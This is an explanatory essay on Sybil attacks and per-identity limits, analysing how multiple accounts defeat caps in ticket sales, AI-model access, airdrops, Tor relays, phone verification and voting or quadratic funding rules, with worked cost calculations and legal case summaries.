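The rules in the theorem depend only on the computing power behind each key. A rule that can use other information may have more options, as *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) shows for futures exchanges. If losing traders can't pay after a sharp price move, an exchange may forcibly reduce the winning traders' positions. The exchange knows the size of each account's position and the account's equity, which is how much money the account is worth.

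A rule called water-filling caps each position at a common multiple of the account's equity. Suppose the multiple is 5 and a trader has a $1,000 position and $100 of equity. The trader keeps $500 of the position. If the trader splits both the position and the equity evenly across ten accounts, each account keeps $50, for the same total of $500. An uneven split doesn't help either, because moving equity to one account lowers the cap on another. The trader therefore gains nothing by splitting, even if accounts are free.

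Water-filling does not resist merging. If the same trader merges with someone who has a $100 position and $100 in equity, the two can keep $1,000 under the same multiple, compared with $600 separately. Schlegel and Mamageishvili find that, among the rules they consider, only proportional reductions resist both splitting and merging. Water-filling also sets no fixed limit on position size, since a trader with ten times the equity can keep ten times as much.

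*Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies contests in which people or AI agents, under any number of names, try to improve on a public best score. In its example, Carol raises the score from 0 to 4, and Alice then raises it to 14 in two steps of 5. If the prizes are $600 for the largest total improvement and $400 for the second largest, Alice gets $600 under one name. If she submits each step under a different name, she takes both prizes and Carol gets nothing.

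They also replayed one track of a real contest under its published prize schedule and found that one entrant could have won $9,600 instead of $6,000 this way, though they do not suggest that anyone did.

As an alternative, they examine fixing a price curve in advance and paying for each step according to how far it moves along the curve. At $100 per point, Alice gets $1,000 for a 10-point gain, however many names she uses. The curve can also make early points worth more than later ones. Alice still gains nothing by dividing a step, because each part starts where the public record left off and the payments add up to the same total. Zanolini and Le prove that if scores are exact and a step's payment depends only on its starting and ending scores, no other kind of rule resists both splitting and merging. However, an entrant who makes all the progress gets all the money.

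The theorem also assumes that keys are free. If they cost something, a rule can depart from proportionality as long as the gain from splitting is less than the cost of the extra keys. In the square-root example with two miners of 9 units each, suppose the reward is $100. A miner who splits 9 units into 4 and 5 increases its expected reward from $50 to about $58.50. No split is profitable if each extra key costs more than about $8.50 per block. But a cost per key does not prevent merging, and it slightly encourages merging under the proportional rule because two miners who merge need one fewer key.

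### Caps when identities are free

Proportional rules don't reward splitting because every unit earns the same amount, whoever holds it. For the same reason, they don't limit anyone's share. If three entities hold 600, 300 and 100 units, they get 60%, 30% and 10% of the reward, and the largest holder can increase its share by acquiring more units.

A cap of 100 units per identity would give each of the three holders a one-third share. But if identities are free, the largest holder can split into six and the second largest into three. Each of the ten identities then counts for 100 units, and the holders' shares return to 60%, 30% and 10%. The cap then gives the same result as a proportional rule and limits only holders who don't split.

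Under a square-root rule with no minimum holding, an entity that divides *x* units equally among *n* identities has a total weight of √(*nx*), which grows without limit as *n* increases. The holder of 100 units could overtake the holder of 600 by creating more identities. Quadratic funding, which adds up the square roots of contributions, has the same weakness.

For a fixed cap to limit an entity's share, extra identities must therefore be scarce, or cost their user more than *vL* each.

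## Account quotas and rate limits in deployed services

Many online services depend on per-identity caps anyway, usually rate limits. The server keeps a counter for each account, access key or network address. When a request arrives, the server adds one to the counter and answers if the counter is below the limit, and otherwise refuses. It resets all the counters to zero at the end of each period, such as an hour.

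When a rate limit applies to each identity, an entity with *n* identities can make *n* times as many requests as an entity with one. Here *n* includes any accounts opened to replace banned ones. The limit works well against a faulty program that repeats one request thousands of times, because such a program doesn't switch accounts. It works against someone deliberately trying to exceed it only as well as the operator can control how many identities that person has.

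### Ticket limits

A limit on concert tickets works the same way, except that the counter applies to one event and never resets. In August 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, under the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act. This 2016 law prohibits circumventing the measures that ticket sellers use to enforce their limits. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), the broker bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in 14 months for nearly $57 million and resold some of them for about $64 million.

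The FTC's allegations involve more than 13,000 accounts, according to the US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). Some had fictitious names, others belonged to friends and relatives, and the broker had bought hundreds from strangers.

The FTC has made similar allegations against Elite Events, a broker in Georgia, and REPS & Co. of San Diego. Giacomazzo (2026), in *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*, describes the REPS suit, which the FTC and the Department of Justice brought in October 2026. These are the alleged purchases for four concerts:

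| Concert | Broker | Accounts | Tickets | Posted limit | Tickets per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift, March 2023 | Key Investment Group | 49 | 273 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Bruce Springsteen, September 2023 | Key Investment Group | 277 | 1,530 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Beyoncé, October 2023 | REPS & Co. | about 1,300 | 7,624 | 4 to 8 | 5.9 |
| Metallica, Virginia Tech | Elite Events | 75 | 277 | 6 | 3.7 |

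For Swift and Metallica, the broker bought more than 45 times as many tickets as one customer was allowed, yet every account could have stayed within the limit. For Springsteen, 277 accounts could have bought only 1,108 tickets at four each, so some accounts must have exceeded the limit.

The complaints also give a rough idea of what an extra account is worth. After ticket costs, the alleged gain per account was about $2,400 for the Swift concert, $640 for Beyoncé and $75 for Springsteen. A broker can reuse the accounts for other concerts. Even a $75 fee per account would therefore do little to deter a broker who expects demand like Swift's, and a fan who wanted two tickets would have to pay it too.

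Ticketmaster looks for people with several accounts. According to the FTC, it compares details such as the name, billing address, network address and browser cookies, and since 2021 it has also compared credit card numbers. But one buyer can have several of each, so the checks mainly make an extra account more trouble to set up.

### What Ticketmaster knew

In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. The FTC cites an internal review in which Ticketmaster found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events.

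A 2018 slide, reproduced in the FTC's complaint against Key Investment Group, breaks these totals down by broker. Key Investment Group had 33,088 tickets across 3,188 accounts, or about ten per account. Reps & Company, apparently the firm that the government sued in 2026, had 102,968 tickets across 1,074 accounts, and another broker had 43,935 tickets across 83 accounts. The number of accounts is therefore a poor guide to how much an entity is buying, although these ratios don't show that anyone broke a particular limit, because the tickets were for many different events.

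Ticketmaster also offers brokers TradeDesk, a program for managing tickets from many accounts in one place. A broker who uses it shows Ticketmaster which accounts belong together. The FTC alleges that a senior executive wrote that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy" to brokers who exceed the limits. It also alleges that in 2021 Ticketmaster decided against outside identity checks because they were "too effective."

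Ticketmaster charges fees on resales as well as first sales, so it had a reason to tolerate the brokers. If the FTC's allegations are true, the company already knew which entities were behind many of the accounts and chose not to apply its limits to them, so better detection would not have helped. The companies deny the allegations, and the FTC selected the internal documents quoted so far.

### Where the ticket cases stand

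Neither of the 2025 cases has produced a finding of liability. Key Investment Group asked the court to dismiss the case against it, arguing that it did not use bots and that Ticketmaster condoned its conduct. The District Court refused on 29 April 2026, holding that the law covers "any person" who circumvents the measures, with or without bots, and applies regardless of how vigorously a seller enforces its own rules. The court left the question of whether Ticketmaster approved of the broker's accounts for later in the case.

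The broker had also filed its own suit. According to Relix's *FTC Files BOTS Act Suit Against Key Investment Group*, the broker objected that the FTC was applying ticket limits meant for individuals to a whole company. It argued that nearly every Fortune 500 company would be breaking the law under that reading.

The dispute is over what counts as the entity. The objection has some force if fifty employees each buy tickets for their own use, but much less if one company controls the accounts and resells the tickets, as the FTC alleges. Ticketmaster's policy at the time required each account to belong to a unique individual and prohibited using several accounts to exceed a limit. In May 2026, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*, the FTC asked a Maryland judge to reconsider a decision that let a constitutional challenge to its case continue.

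A judge denied Ticketmaster and Live Nation's motion to dismiss on 28 September 2026. Sanchez (2026) notes in *Ticketmaster Faces Legal Challenge from FTC and Florida Over Ticket Pricing* that the judge ruled only on whether the claims were legally sufficient. The case now moves to discovery, in which the companies must hand over internal records. Ticketmaster told Houghton (2026), in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*, that it still considers the suit misguided and expects it to fail.

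The REPS case is much larger. The government alleges that the company has spent more than $1.3 billion on over 18.5 million tickets since 2022 and made at least $120.8 million in profit. Stereogum's *DOJ Sues Scalper For Illegally Buying 18.5M Tickets* (2026) quotes the government's argument that consumers might otherwise have bought those tickets at lower prices.

Elite Events settled with the FTC in July 2026, as Sicurella (2026) reports in *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*. The proposed order imposes a penalty of more than $10.7 million, but the FTC will suspend most of it once the company and its two owners have paid $300,000, because they can't afford the rest. The order also bans them from using multiple accounts to get around ticket limits and from paying with cards in anyone's name but the owners'. Unlike Ticketmaster's counter, this ban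 applies to the people themselves, whatever accounts they use. But someone had to identify them first, and the FTC mentions that the owners had boasted about their business in a television documentary.

### Distillation through many accounts

Companies that sell access to AI models also limit what each account can do. Distillation, in which a developer trains a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, can take a very large number of exchanges. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

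In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of extracting its Claude models' abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The overall average was about 690 exchanges per account, but Moonshot's share went through "hundreds" of accounts, which implies an average of at least 3,400 each.

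The accounts gave the developers access to Claude that Anthropic's rules barred, as well as a larger allowance. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so even a single account would have broken its rules. According to Anthropic, the developers used resellers that spread traffic over large networks of accounts and replaced any that it banned. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Counting the accounts therefore doesn't show how many entities were using them or how much of the traffic was for distillation.

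Anthropic identified the developers partly from network addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which it traced to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It also compared MiniMax's activity with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. The evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it described the records without publishing them.

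The Next Web, in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, reported that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies similarly accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), reported that in talks in July Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. That defence answers the complaint about distillation in general, but not the one about fraudulent accounts.

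### Token giveaways

Blockchain projects often reward early users with free tokens in an airdrop. The project assigns each address an amount based on its past transactions. Someone who expects an airdrop can spread activity over hundreds of addresses, which earns them more tokens if the rule gives every active address a minimum amount or caps what one address can get.

Before its 2024 airdrop, LayerZero Labs, which develops software for passing messages between blockchains, tried to get people using multiple addresses to collect extra tokens to identify themselves. Those who reported their own addresses would keep 15% of their intended tokens, and those who stayed silent would get nothing if caught. Confessing therefore gave a higher expected payout only if the chance of being caught was above 85%. The company then published a list of more than 800,000 suspected addresses and offered rewards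 to people who reported others. Such rewards bring in information the project doesn't have, but they also encourage people to accuse honest users.

### Finding accounts that belong together

To apply a limit to entities, an operator has to work out which accounts the same party controls. The usual method is clustering, in which the operator links accounts that share enough traits, such as a payment card, a device or a pattern of activity, and treats each linked group as one participant. On a public blockchain, anyone can see which address supplied another's first funds, so investigators often start by grouping addresses with a common source of funds.

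Patterns across accounts can reveal coordination even when each account looks ordinary. Anthropic saw synchronized traffic and shared payment methods among the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. In an example it gives, a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports data from the security company Cequence on how quickly visitors to a telecom carrier's site adopted a browser update. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to switch to the new version. One stream of traffic went from almost no use of it to about 98% in 48 hours, which suggested that a single operator was updating a fleet of browsers.

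But that operator was running a consumer AI agent, not a Sybil attack. The agent signed in to customers' accounts, checked their bills and looked at phones to buy. Cequence rated more than 270,000 of its transactions as automated but not malicious. The clustering had correctly found a shared operator, but the accounts belonged to different people. If the carrier had treated the whole fleet as one customer, it would have shut out many people who had merely chosen the same software.

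Ordinary customers face the same risk. Ticketmaster's policy allowed it to cancel orders over the limit if they shared a billing address or a credit card number, so two housemates who each wanted six tickets could look like one buyer with twelve. Links can also form chains. If Ann shares a card with Ben, and Ben shares an address with Carla, a simple clustering rule puts Ann and Carla in the same group even though they share neither a card nor an address. On a blockchain, strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange can appear to have the same source of funds.

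A filter with a low error rate can still exclude many honest users when most accounts are honest. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 20,000 belong to Sybil attackers. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 18,000 Sybil accounts and 9,800 honest ones. More than a third of the flagged accounts would be honest. A rule that required stronger evidence would flag fewer honest accounts but miss more attackers.

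The count of flagged accounts therefore includes honest users and omits Sybil accounts that the filter missed. Operators can try to estimate how many it missed by comparing two detection methods. If payment records identify 1,000 Sybil accounts and timing identifies 800, with 400 on both lists, then timing caught 40% of the accounts found through payments. If it caught the same share of all Sybil accounts, there are about 2,000. But an attacker who is careful about payments is probably careful about timing too, so both methods tend to miss the same accounts and the true number is likely to be higher.

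## What an extra identity costs when phone numbers and addresses are shared

An operator who can't tell which accounts belong to the same person can still try to make each account expensive to create. Many services require a phone number for every new account, and other systems require a network address or a particular device. If a service accepts each phone number for up to five accounts, someone who wants 60 accounts needs only 12 numbers instead of 60.

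Maleki and colleagues call this saving identity amortization. It occurs when an entity can get a set of identities for less by sharing resources among them than by using separate resources for each. A phone number that works for five accounts saves nothing if it costs more than five single-use numbers. Where sharing saves money, an operator who multiplies the price of a phone number by the number of accounts will overestimate the cost of an attack.

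### The cost of a set of identities

The simplest version of the model has one kind of shared resource and four quantities:

- *g* is the number of identities the entity wants.
- *K* is the price of one unit of the resource, such as one phone number.
- *m* is the largest number of identities that one unit can support.
- *c* is what the entity has to spend again on every identity, such as the price of an email account. Unlike the *c* in the earlier break-even formula, it leaves out the shared resource.

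If every identity has its own unit, *g* identities cost *g*(*K* + *c*). If up to *m* identities share each unit, the cost is *K* × ⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *gc*. The brackets mean rounding *g*/*m* up, because nobody can buy a fraction of a phone number.

Suppose a phone number costs $1 and supports five accounts, and each account also needs 10 cents of other resources. Ten accounts cost $11 with separate numbers and $3 with two shared ones. An eleventh account costs $1.10 because it needs a third number, but the next four cost 10 cents each.

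An operator who assumes $1.10 per account therefore overestimates the cost of the first ten by a factor of about 3.7. For a whole set of identities, this factor can't exceed *m*, which is five here. But the estimate is 11 times the actual cost of adding one more account to a phone number that is still below its limit.

### Phone-verified accounts in 2013 and 2014

Maleki and colleagues applied the model to phone numbers using prices from *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014). Thomas and colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts from underground merchants and examined 300,000 others that Google had disabled for abuse. Of the abusive accounts, 58% belonged to groups of five or more that shared a phone number.

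An attacker could buy a verification code for 14 cents, which was good for one account, or a SIM card for between 14 and 42 cents. Maleki and colleagues assume that a SIM card supports five accounts. They set *c* at 0.57 cents, which pays for an email account and for a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. These are the costs of 60 accounts:

| Method | Phone verification | Other costs | Total |
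|---|---|---|---|
| 60 codes at $0.14 | $8.40 | $0.34 | $8.74 |
| 12 SIM cards at $0.42 | $5.04 | $0.34 | $5.38 |
| 12 SIM cards at $0.14 | $1.68 | $0.34 | $2.02 |

An operator who assumed that each account costs an attacker the price of one code would overestimate the cost by a factor of 1.6 at the higher SIM price and 4.3 at the lower one. Google doesn't publish its limit on accounts per card, so five is a cautious guess based on observed reuse.

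The market prices are consistent with this explanation. The cheapest phone-verified accounts sold for 8.5 cents each, less than the 14.6 cents that a verification code and the other costs came to. The sellers must have shared numbers or found a cheaper source of them, but Maleki and colleagues can't tell which from the prices.

Thomas and colleagues found evidence of both. For a while, an attacker could solve one CAPTCHA to get a free internet phone number, use it to claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice, and register five accounts with each, for a total of 25 accounts. This method accounted for 60 to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January. Market prices fell by 30 to 40% while merchants relied heavily on free numbers.

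Network addresses were even cheaper. Attackers could rent 15,000 to 30,000 of them for $250 a month, or at most 1.7 cents each. They kept to fewer than 20 accounts per address to avoid attention, so an address near that limit added about a tenth of a cent to the cost of each account.

### Phone prices since then

More recent prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks what vendors charge to receive a verification text for a fake account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives its average prices for the year to July 2025: $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification.

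Prices also differ by platform. The global average was 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and 12 cents for Amazon, compared with 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so someone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily be used to target another. An attacker on those platforms can buy from the cheapest country, so expensive SIM cards in Japan do little to protect Japanese users.

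These averages are only a rough guide to what an attacker pays. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* weights prices by how many verifications vendors have available, not how many they sell. Some verifications also fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another, largely because platforms can recognize and block many virtual numbers. If a vendor charges 10 cents per attempt and gives no refunds, a 21% success rate raises the cost of a working account to about 48 cents. That increase would hardly deter the ticket brokers, who allegedly gained at least about $75 per account.

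Maleki and colleagues reran their example with the US and UK verification prices, keeping the old SIM prices because they had no current ones. The overestimate then ranged from 1.2 to 4.3 times. But their model covers only one service, and a vendor can use one SIM card on hundreds of platforms. If a $3 card brings in 10 cents from each of 50 platforms, the vendor makes $2 after paying for the card, even if every platform allows only one account per number.

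Some phone numbers are free. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) examines disposable numbers, whose incoming messages appear on public websites. People use them to protect their privacy and to commit fraud. With a free number, *K* is zero and the attacker pays only *c* until the service blocks the number or stops accepting new accounts on it.

### Relays per address in Tor

Tor, the anonymity network, sends each user's traffic through several volunteer-run relays. Each relay is an identity, and anyone who runs the relays at both ends of a user's path can compare the timing of the traffic and work out which site the user is visiting. To make running many relays more expensive, the servers that publish the relay list accept only a limited number from each IPv4 address, the older and scarcer kind of internet address.

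Until February 2023, Tor allowed only two relays per IP address, and honest operators complained about the cost. Tor's relay software makes poor use of processors with many threads, so many operators run one relay per thread. According to the Tor Project's *Increase the amount of allowed relays per IP address to 8*, a proposal by relay operators, the price of an address had risen from about €6 in 2013 to between €50 and €55. An operator with 128 relays on one server needed 64 addresses, costing at least €3,200. A limit of eight would reduce this to 16 addresses, costing at least €800. The operators also doubted that the limit of two hindered well-organized attackers.

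Tor raised its limit on relays per IP address to four in February 2023 and to eight at the end of June. In *8 relays pers IP address are allowed from now*, Georg (2023) described the second increase as a stopgap until Tor has relay software that makes better use of modern processors.

Maleki and colleagues calculated how much the change could have helped an attacker who wanted to control a quarter of Tor's hidden-service directories. These relays store the information that users need to reach websites whose location Tor conceals. The number of relays an attacker runs matters more for directories than for some other roles, because Tor assigns directory positions per relay but favors relays with more bandwidth for those other roles.

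Just before the first increase, Tor had 2,814 such directories. An attacker would have had to add 938 to hold a quarter of the new total. That takes 469 addresses at two relays per address, 235 at four and 118 at eight. The saving depends on the ratio between the price of an address and the cost of running a relay. Maleki and colleagues could not find this ratio, so they tried several. If running a relay costs one unit and an address costs five, going from two relays per address to eight cuts the attacker's total cost from 3,283 units (469 × 5 + 938) to 1,528 (118 × 5 + 938).

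By August 2023 the number of directories had grown to about 4,337, so an attacker would also have needed more relays. The table compares the cost under the limit of eight with the February cost under the limit of two:

| Price of an address ÷ cost of running a relay | With 2,814 existing directories | With about 4,337 existing directories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.9% lower | 15.6% higher |
| 5 | 53.5% lower | 28.4% lower |
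| 20 | 68.0% lower | 50.9% lower |

Maleki and colleagues don't claim that the higher limit caused this growth, and they didn't measure an attack or find that anyone had exploited the change. Their calculation leaves out bandwidth requirements and the chance that Tor notices the new relays.

### Real attacks on Tor

*Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (2016) searched nine years of Tor's records for relays under common control. In the largest attack it describes, an attacker started 4,615 relays on Google's cloud service in December 2014. Under Tor's limit of two relays per address, this required at least 2,308 addresses, so the limit did not keep the attacker out. But such a large group was easy to spot, and Tor removed it within ten hours, before any of the relays could become hidden-service directories.

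A much smaller group lasted longer. By the end of January 2014 its operators had 121 Tor relays, which they used to identify people looking up hidden services. Tor did not block the relays until July, when the operators were using 123 addresses. They had apparently not needed to put two relays on each address.

Attackers can also reuse an address over time. In 2013, a group that probably belonged to a research project used 88 addresses for 1,424 relay identities, or about 16 per address, by repeatedly changing the relays' keys over 48 hours. A limit of two relays per address at a time doesn't prevent this. Maleki and colleagues' model doesn't cover it, because it counts only identities that exist at the same time.

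An attacker who controls a botnet, a network of infected machines, doesn't have to buy addresses. In 2010, 649 relays joined Tor, probably from a botnet. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the Kimwolf botnet infected millions of devices, such as TV boxes and routers, and disrupted I2P, another anonymity network, in February 2026.

Tor still has to look for relays run by the same operator. *Sybil Attack on 2025-11-20* (2025) reports that on 20 November 2025 someone added about 900 relays with names resembling those of established operators. The post urges the real operators to link their relays to a verifiable operator ID so that others can tell them from the impostors. This protects an operator's reputation, but an unfamiliar relay without an ID may still belong to an honest newcomer.

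### Raising prices or limiting sharing

The obvious response to cheap identities is to make the required resource more expensive, but this can miss the attacker. In the phone example with 42-cent SIM cards, an honest user who wants one account buys a code, while the attacker buys 12 cards. Maleki and colleagues compared several changes, letting the attacker switch to the cheapest option each time:

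| Change | Added cost for the attacker's 60 accounts | Added cost for one honest account |
|---|---|---|
| Codes cost 1 cent more | None | 1 cent |
| SIM cards cost 1 cent more | 12 cents | None |
| Every account costs 1 cent more | 60 cents | 1 cent |
| At most four accounts per number | $1.26 | None |
| At most three accounts per number | $3.36 | None |

A higher code price burdens only honest users. An attacker does pay more when SIM prices rise, but spreads the increase over five accounts. Governments can raise SIM prices or restrict bulk use, and in April 2025 the UK passed a law against SIM farms, which run thousands of cards to verify fake accounts. But vendors can switch to numbers from other countries. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, the vendors in the Cambridge study stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling foreign ones.

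A limit of three accounts per number restores the full price of $8.74, because a 42-cent SIM card then costs 14 cents per account, the same as a code. If SIM cards cost only 14 cents, the limit has to be one. The right limit therefore depends on prices that vary by country and change over time. With the recent verification prices, Maleki and colleagues calculate a limit of one in the United States and between one and four in the United Kingdom, depending on the price of a SIM card.

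Limits on sharing seem to have worked for Google, at least for a time. In January 2014, it blocked the free internet phone numbers that attackers got by solving CAPTCHAs, and allowed only one account on each of the other internet numbers it knew of. Account prices then returned to their earlier level. When Thomas and colleagues bought more accounts in April, only 12% used the internet phone carrier that 80% of the earlier accounts had used, but some used internet phone services that the researchers had not seen before.

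The same limits affect people who have good reasons to share a number, such as a parent who sets up accounts for two children. Google also restricted numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies to one account each, yet Thomas and colleagues found that 91% to 99% of registrations were legitimate at the large carriers they examined in those countries. The "None" in the table applies only to honest users with one account. Maleki and colleagues did not estimate the cost to anyone who needs more.

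Adding a cost to every account avoids this problem, but everyone has to pay it. To reduce the overestimate from 1.6 to 1.2 this way, the operator would have to raise the cost of an honest user's only account from about 15 cents to 34 cents. The limit of three removes the overestimate without charging that user anything, but the attacker can still buy as many accounts as before, at about 15 cents each.

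## One person, one vote and quadratic funding under multiplied identities

Suppose 520 people choose one option and 480 choose another in a vote that counts each identity once. One of the 480 can reverse the result with 41 extra identities, which would cost about $6 at 15 cents per account. The attacker needs only enough identities to exceed the margin, so close votes are cheap to steal even when many people take part.

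### Rules that ignore extra votes

Auction and voting theorists call Sybil-proof rules false-name-proof. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, each winner pays the amount by which its bid reduces the value the other bidders get. If everyone has one identity, nobody gains by lying about what the goods are worth to them. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) showed in *The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* that this design is not false-name-proof in internet auctions that sell several goods at once.

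Suppose Ann would pay $10 for a pair of radio licenses, Bob would pay $9, and neither has any use for a single license. Ann should win. But Bob can register as two bidders who each offer $10 for a different license, and together they outbid her by $20 to $10. Each winner pays only the value that its presence takes from the other bidders. The others could get at most $10 of value without Bob's first false bidder, and they still get $10 with it because the second wins a license. The first therefore pays nothing, and the same is true of the second, so Bob gets both licenses for free.

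Conitzer (2008), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, asked which voting rules work when anyone can freely cast extra votes. The rule may use chance, but it must be false-name-proof, meaning that no one gains by voting under extra identities. It must also treat all options alike and never make anyone better off by not voting. For two options, the most responsive rule that qualifies is to follow a unanimous vote and otherwise toss a fair coin, even when the vote is a million to one.

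To see why, suppose both options already have some votes. If one more vote for option A raised A's chance of winning, an existing supporter of A would cast it under a false name. If it lowered A's chance, a new supporter of A would do better not to vote. So the extra vote can't change A's chance, and the same is true of votes for B. A vote of a million to one must therefore give A the same chance as a vote of one to one, which is one half if the rule treats the options alike. The first vote for an option can still matter, because that option has no existing supporter who could have cast it under a false name, so the rule can treat a unanimous vote differently from a split one.

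*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that if voters can have any preferences, no voting rule that avoids chance can treat all options equally while ensuring that nobody gains by voting under extra identities or by abstaining. If two options have one vote each, for instance, the rule must still pick a winner, so it has to favor one of them. A committee could keep its current policy unless every vote is for a change. Extra votes would then help neither side, but a single opponent could block any change.

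### When each extra vote has a cost

Majority rule is easy to exploit because one vote can move an option's chance of winning from zero to certainty. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, found that if extra votes cost something, a rule can let each vote slightly raise an option's chance of winning, as long as the increase is worth no more to the voter than the vote costs.

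Suppose winning is worth $100 to each voter and an extra vote costs $1. Each vote of an option's lead can then raise its chance of winning by one percentage point above 50%. An option that leads by 510 to 490 has a 70% chance of winning, and one that leads by 50 votes is certain to win. If an extra vote cost 15 cents, certainty would require a lead of 334 votes. Large electorates usually produce bigger margins than that, and Wagman and Conitzer proved that the chance of choosing the majority's option approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

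This depends on voters paying for their own false votes. If ten supporters split the $1, each pays 10 cents for an increase they value at $1. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that resists such groups, but it has a fairly low chance of choosing the majority's option, even in a large electorate. The designer also has to know how much the outcome is worth to the voter with the most at stake.

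### Favoring the status quo

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon instead allow some Sybil votes but assume a limit on their share. Their rules treat the status quo as a special option that needs less support than any change. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes their two goals, safety and liveness. Safety means that Sybils can't change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and liveness means that the genuine voters can change it despite the Sybils.

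Suppose up to 100 of 1,000 votes come from Sybil identities. For a change to have the support of most of the 900 honest voters even if all the Sybils vote for it, it needs more than 450 + 100 = 550 votes. In general, if Sybils cast a share *s* of the votes, the threshold is (1 + *s*)/2. But the Sybils may vote against the change instead, and then the honest voters have to reach the threshold by themselves:

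| Sybil share of 1,000 votes | Votes needed for a change | Honest support needed if all Sybils vote against |
|---|---|---|
| None | 501 | 50.1% |
| 10% | 551 | 61.2% |
| 20% | 601 | 75.1% |
| 30% | 651 | 93.0% |
| 34% | 671 | Impossible, with only 660 honest voters |

Once Sybils cast a third of the votes, honest voters can't change anything, even if they are unanimous. Below that level, the rule still helps an attacker who wants to keep the status quo, since 200 Sybils can defeat a change that 70% of honest voters want. The rule also requires an estimate of the Sybil share, which is hard to make because detection misses careful attackers.

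Abstention makes this worse, because honest people often don't vote while an attacker can use every false identity. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Shapiro, Shahaf and Talmon, 2020) adds virtual votes for the status quo to compensate. If there are 100 Sybils and only 450 of the 900 honest voters turn out, 100 virtual votes bring the total to 650, and a change needs 326 votes. If the Sybils all oppose the change, it needs support from 72% of the honest voters who turned out, compared with 61% at full turnout. If only 200 honest people voted, they couldn't pass a change over the Sybils' opposition even if they all agreed. The paper shows that this rule makes the best possible tradeoff between safety and liveness, but increasing one still reduces the other.

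### Quadratic voting

One person, one vote also does not account for how much people care. In quadratic voting, people can buy several votes on an issue, and *v* votes cost *v*² credits. The tenth vote costs 19 credits, because nine votes cost 81 and ten cost 100. Voters keep buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to them, so someone who cares twice as much buys about twice as many. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) cites a proof by Lalley and Weyl that, under standard economic assumptions, this leads to approximately the best collective decisions in large populations.

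A voter who spreads *v* votes evenly over *n* identities pays *n* × (*v*/*n*)² = *v*²/*n*. Ten votes cost 100 credits from one identity, but a total of 10 credits when split across ten identities. If the system gives each identity its own free budget of 100 credits, a voter with ten identities can cast 100 votes instead of 10.

A cost per identity limits the damage but doesn't restore the quadratic price. If each identity costs the equivalent of *c* credits, casting *v* votes through *n* identities costs *v*²/*n* + *cn* in total. This is lowest at *n* = *v*/√*c*, where it equals 2*v*√*c*. With *c* = 4, ten votes are cheapest with five identities, at 20 credits for the votes and 20 for the identities. A hundred votes cost 400 credits instead of 10,000. Anyone willing to split therefore pays a constant 4 credits per vote instead of the rising price meant to restrain large buyers.

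### Quadratic funding

Buterin and colleagues extended the idea to donations. If a project's donors give *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, its total funding is

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

A sponsor or a tax pays the difference between *F* and the donations themselves, which is called the match.

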